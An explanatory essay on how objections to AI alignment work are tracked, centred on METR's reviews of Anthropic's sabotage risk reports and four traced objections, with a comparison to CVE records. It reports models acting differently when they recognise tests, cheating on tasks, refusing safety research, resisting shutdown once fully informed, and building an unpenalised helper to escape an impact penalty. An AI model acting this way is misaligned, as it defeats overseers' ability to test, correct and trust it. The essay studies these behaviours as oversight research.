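One of the three significant issues concerned what METR calls evaluation awareness. Anthropic's alignment assessment relies partly on placing a model in invented situations and watching for misbehaviour, but a model that notices it is being tested may not behave as it would in real use. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. METR wasn't very worried yet, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern. It recommended testing whether models could tell an evaluation from real use.

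### Two versions of one review

Anthropic shared its next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on February 11, 2026. METR returned a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* therefore has two versions, one for each draft, and an appendix reprints every issue that METR removed. The totals follow.

| Type of issue | February version | Removed | March version |
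|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Minor | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Resolved by private correspondence | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Anthropic's revisions therefore closed about a third of the open issues in a week. The appendix still records these objections, even though the passages that prompted them are gone.

But the appendix doesn't describe the fixes. In the February version, for example, METR complained that Anthropic's main argument treated one stage of training, reinforcement learning, as the likely source of dangerous goals, although other stages might also produce them. METR removed this significant issue in March. Anthropic might have added evidence about the other stages, which would make the objection "answered" on the definitions used here, or limited its claim to reinforcement learning, which would make it "narrowed". A reader has to compare two versions of Anthropic's report to find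 out what changed.

When METR (2026) published both reviews on March 12, it was still waiting for Anthropic to update the public report. METR expected the new version to resemble the March 3 draft, "though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised another review if any differences changed its opinion.

Partial fixes are harder to find. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. In February, METR doubted this and asked for evidence that changes of that size don't affect a model's alignment. In March it kept the doubt but dropped the request. METR says in the appendix that it edited a few of the remaining issues, but doesn't say which.

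In 2025, Anthropic listed the assumptions that would have to stay true for its conclusion to cover later models. One was that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. METR also noticed that the 2026 report omitted this assumption, and rated the omission a significant issue. The assumption was still missing in March.

The issue about evaluation awareness has the same wording in both versions, and by then it was part of METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. METR expected models to recognize that the test scenarios were artificial. It considered the results "not very informative" unless Anthropic investigated how often this happened and how it changed the models' behaviour.

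This doubt affected other parts of the review. METR marked its agreement as "uncertain" for only one claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. In a separate significant issue, METR says that Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to sabotage are weaker because they rely on the same assessment. Some of the six significant issues in March are therefore related, and good evidence about evaluation awareness might resolve several at once.

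### Issues closed on evidence the public can't see

The three issues in February that METR had resolved privately show how much the label can cover.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this was weak evidence without an analysis of the cause. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic told it something about the cause, but readers don't know what Anthropic said.

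In the second case, METR asked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned cheating when the model cheated on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that it generally did. Readers can't check this, but they can see what Anthropic claimed because METR published the answer.

The third issue concerned a test whose results Anthropic had withheld because it thought the model hadn't shown its full ability. Anthropic privately confirmed that the model had performed poorly, then added information to the March draft, and METR removed the issue.

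All three issues have the same status in the February review, although one reply was secret, another was second-hand and the third was on its way to publication. A register would need to record who can see each reply and whether it satisfied the critic.

METR also downgraded an issue because of private evidence. Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used for reinforcement learning to see whether any rewarded a model for seeking power. METR originally considered the report's lack of detail about the scan a significant issue. It reduced the issue to minor after Anthropic shared more results and described a human review. METR disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those.

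Sometimes a private reply raised a new doubt. Anthropic told METR that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR checks the redactions in Anthropic's reports, assessing their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affect any of METR's disagreements. It found all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the private correspondence used to close these issues, so that evidence received less scrutiny than the redacted passages.

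### A survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued there that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

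Five of the 16 had first given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR treated this as a minor issue in its March review and wrote that all five had changed their answers. In its later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR reports learning from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, which METR called a significant issue.

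The survey had other weaknesses. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%. METR also suspected that the title and wording encouraged people to give low estimates. Its own experiments on programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

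METR also objected that showing a model can't fully automate research doesn't show that the risk is low, because AI might speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction of the research. A better survey wouldn't have resolved this objection.

METR judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion, because neither its own tests nor months of public use had given any sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a key field.

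METR's severity scheme can understate flaws in a report's argument. An issue is critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion, so evidence from elsewhere can keep an issue out of that category even when the report's own argument fails. Suppose the company selling the approval-trained homework helper supports its safety claim with worthless ratings, but the helper has already worked well in schools for a year. A reviewer using METR's scheme could call the ratings a significant issue and still agree that the helper is safe. METR says that without the outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. A register that copied only the severities would omit how much they depended on that evidence.

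METR again wrote two versions of its review. The second lists four significant issues and three minor ones, one fewer of each than the first, because METR expected Anthropic to edit the report, for instance to make clear that one employee hadn't directly answered. METR recommends the first version to readers, which is sensible because Anthropic had yet to publish those edits. Until it does, a record should mark the miscount as conceded and the correction as pending.

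### The August report and the objection about testing

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. He found this mildly reassuring, assuming the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

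Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes METR's main disagreement from March among its limitations, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". The alignment assessment still supports part of the argument, namely that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

By listing the limitation, the laboratory concedes that the doubt is reasonable, but doing so doesn't provide the two measurements METR had asked for: how often models notice a test and what difference that makes.

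In November, Anthropic published figures on how often its models showed evaluation awareness during testing, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used interpretability tools to look for signs of this awareness in each test transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

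This isn't enough to correct the assessment. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort to measure how common evaluation awareness is, but objects that the card contains little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, the assessment is too optimistic. Readers can't tell from the 43% alone how large the error is, or even whether it runs in that direction.

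*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that did measure an effect. The experimenter gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2, a task on which it could cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a test of behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the experimenter picked the prompt change that had been most revealing in earlier work. It also concerned cheating, which is much less serious than sabotage. Still, the result makes METR's objection harder to dismiss, because it shows that a model's knowledge that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour.

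| Date | How the objection appears | Evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One of METR's three significant issues | None yet; METR suggests tests |
| February and March 2026 | METR's main disagreement, with the same wording in both versions | None that changed METR's rating |
| August 2026 | A limitation in Anthropic's report | An admission, which measures nothing by itself |
| November 2026 | A complaint about a newer model's system card | Anthropic's figures on frequency, and one outside test of the effect |

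The objection is easy to find at every stage, but no document connects the stages, and each one concerns a different model. Evidence that Mythos 5.2 notices tests more often can't show how much noticing tests distorted the assessment of Opus 4.6, so the March issue, which was about Opus 4.6, is still open.

### What METR found in the August report

METR reviewed two parts of the August report separately. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Barnes is the researcher who raised the obfuscated arguments objection to debate. Mowshowitz (2026) headed his discussion in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which would also fairly summarize the reviews in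 March and May.

METR published the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Here METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the public report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would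 have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, and only readers of the private report could have seen what was wrong with it.

### Who decides what METR can publish

Anthropic has had some control over the text of every one of these reviews.

| Review | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic did with them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Made no changes |
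| March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Had METR reword one minor issue to reveal less |
| May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Made no redactions |
| October 20, 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Made no redactions; its feedback led to minor edits |
| November 5, 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes every redaction important to its conclusions |

A veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to get it published. METR had some protection in the March and May reviews because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it was never published. METR also wanted to limit Anthropic's redaction rights in future.

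In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives the evaluators.

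Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that under accountants' standards, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

The May review is good evidence that these ties haven't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. While Anthropic still held a veto, METR published its finding that the report didn't support its own conclusion. However, METR has agreed in each review that the risk was low. It might have done so because the risk really was low or because the reviewers were reluctant to reach a harsher verdict, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Gyges is clearly right that METR has no power to make Anthropic fix an issue; METR can only keep listing it.

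The terms changed on October 15, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also set conditions for evaluators' independence, such as holding no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. The new terms address the objection to the veto, but they don't remove the social ties, and the access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

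Giving reviewers more access also creates a problem for readers, who may not be able to see the evidence behind the conclusions. Alongside its November review, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

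In March, by contrast, redacted information hadn't greatly influenced METR's conclusions. As METR's access improved, its readers had to take more on trust.

Anthropic uses this arrangement, in which evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, because some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who co-wrote the original ELK report, argues that this is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts against accepted rules, but evaluators of AI risk have to rely on their own judgement. If other researchers can't see the evidence, they can't find mistakes in that judgement or develop better methods.

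Anthropic is probably right that it can't publish everything. But the figure of 1.97 and a scan's failure on 4% of training tasks both became public without the rest of the private report. Details like these give readers something to dispute, but they are missing for some of the privately resolved issues.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI set up a similar arrangement in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. An objection raised in these reviews could delay a release. METR, by contrast, finished reviewing the Opus 4.6 report weeks after the model's release, so it could use the lack of major incidents as evidence, but its objections came too late to affect the launch.

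In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. With a delay of a few months, a review could appear after a newer model has replaced the one reviewed, as happened with METR's May review of Anthropic's research claims, which explicitly didn't cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

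METR now works inside both companies, so it could use the same severity scheme for both and let readers compare them. But dividing the work among four assessors may make individual objections harder to follow. If Apollo Research questions a test and Goodfire later finds relevant evidence, someone will have to connect the two publications. METR's unnumbered issues are already hard to trace even when one organisation writes all the reviews.

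## Judging whether an objection was resolved or lost

METR can follow up on the issues it raised because it keeps reviewing the same company. Nobody does this for alignment research as a whole, and no published study seems to have measured what share of objections researchers answer, concede or lose track of. Such a study would need a fairly complete list of objections. Arb Research has the widest index of the field, but its team thinks the index misses many critiques. For now, the best evidence comes from other sciences where someone has counted how objections were handled, and from individual objections that a reader can trace.

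### What rebuttals do to citations

In 2011, Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington studied seven well-known fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this*, the seven papers had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323, or about 426 per paper and 13 per rebuttal. Part of the gap is because the rebuttals are newer, but the originals still averaged 17 times more citations per year.

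Banobi and colleagues also rated how strongly each citing paper supported the original, on a scale where 5 meant full support and 3 meant neutrality. The few authors who cited a rebuttal were on average only neutral about the original. Of the papers that cited a rebuttal, 8% presented the rebuttal as supporting the original.

This was a small study of one field. *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) points out that all seven papers had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, whose papers get many citations anyway. Researchers can also cite a paper without believing the disputed part of it. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited an article known for projecting the collapse of all marine fisheries by 2048, and found that only 11% of them mentioned the projection.

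*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used a larger and less selective set of papers. Three projects had repeated experiments from 80 papers in psychology journals, economics journals, *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had about 16 more citations a year than the others, and the gap didn't change significantly after the projects announced the failures. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also checked about 2,000 later papers that cited at least one of 34 failed papers, and found that only 12% acknowledged the failure.

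Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting findings, which also attract more citations. They couldn't test this explanation, and they don't claim that unreliable results cause citations. They also mention earlier evidence that retracted papers lose citations. A notice on the paper itself may therefore reduce citations more than a separate rebuttal does, although the drop could also be because a retraction is a harsher verdict.

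These numbers don't apply directly to alignment, because a failed replication is a test result, whereas many objections to agendas are arguments that an author may have read and rejected. But the studies show that a proposal's popularity is poor evidence that anyone has dealt with its critics, so a reader has to check what later papers cite.

### Five steps for tracing an objection

1. Find the first statement of the objection. Search for the idea as well as its usual name, and copy the exact claim it attacks.
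2. Look for replies by the agenda's authors in the comments, in later posts that link to the objection, and in newer versions of the proposal.
3. Find recent papers that build on the proposal, and search their text and references for the critic's name and for the objection's key terms.
4. Assign a status, and quote the sentence that justifies it.
5. Write down what would change the status, with the date and the places searched.

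The last step matters most for objections marked "open", because a search can easily miss a reply. Two people who follow the first three steps should find mostly the same documents. They may still disagree about an objection's status, but anyone can then see why.

The four cases below are hand-picked, so they can't show what share of objections gets lost. Each has a clear proposal and a clear objection, which probably makes these cases easier to trace than most. Each case's status is based on the works named here, and a reply in a talk, a book or a comment thread could change it.

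### An AI that has finished learning what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In this framework, a robot tries to give a person what they want without knowing at first what that is. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this gives the robot reasons to stay uncertain and defer to human judgement. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell applied the idea to an off switch.

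Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. Even if the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone.

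The objection, which a LessWrong page calls the *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that the robot may do better by avoiding being switched off, watching the person until it knows what they want, and then acting only if the action is good. This strategy is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Once the robot has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown from the start.

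This would be harmless if the robot always learned the right values, but its designers might give it a faulty rule for learning them. It would then become confident in the wrong values and resist correction, much like an AI with a fixed goal. One possible repair is to make the robot believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people. But then it would learn nothing about its goal from what people do, even when they reach for the switch, so it would have no reason to defer to them.

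It's hard to say who raised this objection first. The LessWrong page describes the field as of 2017. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the off-switch paper itself warned that an agent with another source of the same information might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide. Both sides therefore seem to accept the mechanism but disagree about how much it damages the agenda.

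The argument about fully updated deference is on record but hard to follow. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as MIRI's attempt to convince Russell's research centre at Berkeley that the centre's agenda won't work. The blog's author needed "a really long time" to understand it, and a forum user posted *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* to check their reading of it.

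Later papers have found other limits. *The Oversight Game* says that a 2025 generalization of the off-switch game, which Russell co-wrote, shows that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the original result requires an AI that is already trying to do what a person wants, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead proposes an AI with five separate goals in strict order of priority, the first of which is deferring to people. The AI waits for permission because deferring is its top goal, not because it is uncertain, so the objection doesn't apply in its original form. The paper discusses the off-switch game at length but doesn't cite the page on fully updated deference.

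The off-switch result has been narrowed to the claim that uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer "while people are its best source of information about its goal". The objection to the wider hope that uncertainty will keep a very capable AI open to correction is still unresolved. A learning rule that reliably led to the right values would change this, and according to the LessWrong page it would also remove most of the problem.

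### A robot that builds a helper

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to stop an AI from causing large side effects or gaining too much power while it pursues its goal. Alexander Turner introduced it in a forum post, then developed it with colleagues in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers choose some extra goals, and the AI pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them:

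penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the AI could expect for extra goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. An AI that suddenly becomes able to achieve many goals has probably gained power, so it should receive a large penalty.

Stuart Armstrong published a counterexample in a forum post, *Appendix*, in early 2020. A robot gets a reward of 1 for pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Some squares along the corridor would let it teleport anywhere, an ability that represents great power. The only extra goal is to reach a red button, which the robot can do only by teleporting.

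Suppose the red button is worth 100, discounted by 10% for every turn it takes to reach it. A robot two moves from a teleporting square can reach the button in three turns, so its attainable reward is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. One step closer, that reward rises to 81. So far, AUP works as intended. The penalty for that step is 8.1, far more than the blue button is worth, so the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves away.

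But the robot can also build a helper robot from parts beside it. It stays two moves from a teleporting square while it builds, so it incurs no penalty. Once the helper is ready, the first robot does nothing forever, which is not penalized either because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing. The helper, which has no penalty, walks to the nearest teleporting square and presses the blue button.

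Turner's reply of February 27, 2020 appears in the list of later posts that link to *Appendix*. Turner changed the penalty so that it applied when the AI became better at its own main goal, partly to rule out such tricks. A commenter objected that the new penalty was a poor measure of power and could no longer prevent side effects.

Armstrong then described a way around the new version, one that a user called Ofer had noticed first. The robot programs its helper to hold the robot back for one turn if the helper is finished on time, and to start work immediately if the helper is finished a turn late. Building and pausing then lead to equally good results, so building doesn't count as a gain. Armstrong concluded that AUP fails whenever an agent can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions. Turner basically agreed, but expected the problem to be a fixable design flaw, like several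 earlier ones.

The objection is therefore conceded unless someone finds a penalty that works despite such restrictions. Separately, at the end of the same series of posts, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve the side-effect problem for subhuman agents across a very wide range of real tasks.

Whether later readers learn of the objection depends on which papers they read. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) has a section on it, which explains that a helper can defeat penalties for gaining abilities but not penalties for losing them, and only if the first robot doesn't control the helper. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty and lists three limitations of the original, but none of them concerns helpers, and the paper doesn't cite Armstrong's 2020 posts.

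Nayebi also reuses AUP, as the fourth of the five goals, without citing Armstrong's posts. However, the paper requires any new agent the AI creates to inherit all five goals. Nayebi takes this requirement from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, which listed "corrigible progeny" among the properties of a correctable AI. Someone who searched only for Armstrong's name would wrongly conclude that Nayebi had ignored the problem.

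### A probe that finds the wrong thing

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, describes contrast-consistent search, a four-step method meant to find out what a language model knows without using any correct answers. This problem is close to the one in ARC's contest.

1. Put each question to the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
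2. Record the model's internal activity for each answer.
3. Use a probe to turn each recording into a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
4. Adjust the probe so that the two probabilities are consistent and confident.

The probe's error on each question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, so a probe that always answered ½ would have an error of ¼ even though it would be perfectly consistent.

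Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can pass this test. For example, a probe might detect only whether a question mentions a city, calling "Yes" true if it does and "No" true if it doesn't. For "Is Paris in Spain?" the probe wrongly calls "Yes" true, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, but still gets a perfect score because its error is (1 − 1)² + 0 = 0.

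The proof shows only that this can happen, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments and found settings in which such methods picked out some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They recommended checks for future methods and predicted that it would remain hard to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

Another group accepted the criticism and tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that contrast-consistent search first removes the most prominent difference between the two recordings, the wording of "Yes" and "No". It then implicitly treats the next most prominent feature as knowledge. The repair normalizes the recordings within clusters of similar examples to remove other distracting features too.

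This objection is narrowed. The new assumption is that the method finds knowledge "if knowledge is the most prominent feature left". Removing distractions doesn't deal with the simulated character, whose beliefs may be just as prominent as the model's own. A method that could reliably tell the two sets of beliefs apart would change the status to answered.

### Researchers who objected to their own agenda

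A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each feature, unlike a typical neuron, would represent one concept, so that people could see which concepts a model was using.

Google DeepMind's own interpretability team raised the objection in 2025. The argument was that sparse autoencoders should help with practical tasks if they recover a model's real concepts. Lewis Smith and colleagues tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and simpler probes did better. They announced both the negative results and the decision to give this research a lower priority in the title of their post. Arb Research lists the post among DeepMind's outputs. Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems in the field came out in January 2025, too early to include the post.

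A poor result on one task doesn't show that the features are meaningless or useless elsewhere. In another 2025 paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams looked for a goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three of them found it, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. This may be a fairer test, because investigators can build a simple probe only if they already know what they are looking for.

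The newer approach has an entry in the yearly index, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes it as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The entry estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the approach, and includes both the audit and a statement of the approach by Neel Nanda, Smith and others from DeepMind.

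The DeepMind team conceded the objection as it applied to its own work and moved most of its effort elsewhere. The objection remains open for other groups. Anthropic was still using interpretability in November 2026, when it reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had looked inside the model for signs that it recognized tests. This doesn't show whether DeepMind was right to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, because interpretability includes many other tools. Repeated comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simpler tools, on tasks where nobody knows the target in advance, would be better evidence.

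### Answered, abandoned or renamed

| Objection | Reply | Where later readers can find it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that has learned all it can will stop deferring | The off-switch paper noted the condition | LessWrong and a 2022 blog post; not cited by Nayebi | Narrowed for the off-switch result, open for the agenda |
| A helper can escape the AUP penalty | Turner changed the penalty, then agreed that a problem remained | Naiff and Goel's review; not in Overman and Bayati | Conceded |
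| Any prominent feature can pass the consistency test | A repair by other researchers | The paper describing the repair | Narrowed |
| Sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler tools | The team that found this changed direction | Arb Research's list of DeepMind's outputs | Conceded at DeepMind, open elsewhere |

None of the four objections counts as answered. Two have been at least partly narrowed, including the objection that a dishonest AI debater can hide a flaw in a long argument. None is completely lost, but the objection about helpers comes closest, because a reader of the 2019 paper and the 2026 paper that adapts its penalty won't learn that the penalty's inventor conceded a problem with it.

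Only the work on sparse autoencoders gives a clear example of researchers cutting back because of an objection. The record is unusually good because the post's title gives the reason. The Shallow Review's graveyard of inactive agendas doesn't give reasons. An objection can also become relevant again if an agenda is revived. This would have happened if someone had marked the objection to AUP "moot" in 2021 because nobody was using the penalty, since Nayebi adopted the penalty in 2025.

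Objections that return under a new name are harder to recognize. One test is whether a full answer to the new objection would also answer the old one. Farquhar and colleagues worry that a probe will report what a simulated character believes. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues worried that a reporter would output what a human observer would believe. If the character is a human observer, a method that solved the newer problem would solve the older one too, so a register should link the two entries.

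The test is less clear for Armstrong's helper and the 2015 requirement about progeny. Nayebi's rule covers new agents that the AI starts with an explicit command, but Armstrong's robot assembles its helper by hand. Armstrong also pointed out that the "helper" could be just a boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the button. A rule about inherited goals can't apply to a boulder, so the two objections overlap but need separate entries.

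## How software security keeps its records

Software security also once had trouble with overlapping reports and changing names. In the 1990s, companies that sold scanning tools each used their own names for flaws, so a customer with two tools couldn't tell whether both had found the same flaw. In 1999 the research organisation MITRE began giving every publicly known flaw a single CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, and most of the industry now uses these identifiers.

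### From private report to public entry

CVE-2026-26980 is a flaw in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters. It let someone who hadn't logged in read a site's whole database. Anthropic (2026) lists it among the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software.

Someone who finds such a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the program's maintainers privately, set a deadline, and publish the details when it expires. Anthropic has so far allowed 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the flaw in the meantime, but AI models increasingly rediscover the same flaws. If the maintainers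 don't respond to the first report, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

People who find software flaws don't always publish them by their own deadlines. Anthropic acknowledges that it reported some serious flaws more than 90 days ago and hasn't published them yet. It is giving the software's maintainers another 30 days.

A deadline for replies could help critics of alignment agendas, even though they rarely need secrecy. Soares stopped showing researchers his drafts because doing so took too long. He could have given them two weeks to reply and then published, noting who hadn't answered.

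Several hundred organisations, many of them software companies, can assign CVE numbers. Each record is in one of three states. "Reserved" means someone has taken the number but the details aren't public yet. "Published" means anyone can read what the flaw is and which products it affects. "Rejected" means nobody should use the number, perhaps because the same flaw already had one. A rejected number stays on the list, so people who find it in an old document can learn what happened to it.

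A published record can also be tagged "disputed", such as when the software's maker denies that the behaviour is a flaw. The tag shows a disagreement without settling it. It would suit several statuses in the earlier tables. For example, neither side has agreed to the statuses given for Matolcsi's objections to ARC.

Most records also get a severity score from 0 to 10, based on fixed questions such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much data they could read or change. The Ghost flaw scored 9.1, just above the 9.0 threshold for "critical". Even with fixed questions, people disagree about severity, so Anthropic records up to three ratings for each flaw, from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

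A severe flaw may never be exploited, so the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that under a June 2026 directive, how quickly federal agencies must fix a flaw depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to fix the most urgent flaws.

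| Step in software security | Closest practice in alignment |
|---|---|
| Private report | Some critics share drafts, as METR does with Anthropic |
| Deadline for a response | None |
| Shared identifier | None; davidad's 13 numbers identify general problems, not objections |
| Reserved | METR's announcement that a review is under way |
| Published | A post, comment or paper |
| Rejected | A note on a mistaken objection, as on the post about METR's benchmark |
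| Disputed | None; the disagreement stays in the comments |
| Severity score | METR's three grades, which measure the effect on a report's conclusion |
| Catalogue of exploited flaws | None, though some experiments show a predicted failure happening |

### Keeping a record of a secret

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. It can't describe a flaw before the maintainers have had time to fix it, so it first publishes only a date and a hash. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the document from the hash.

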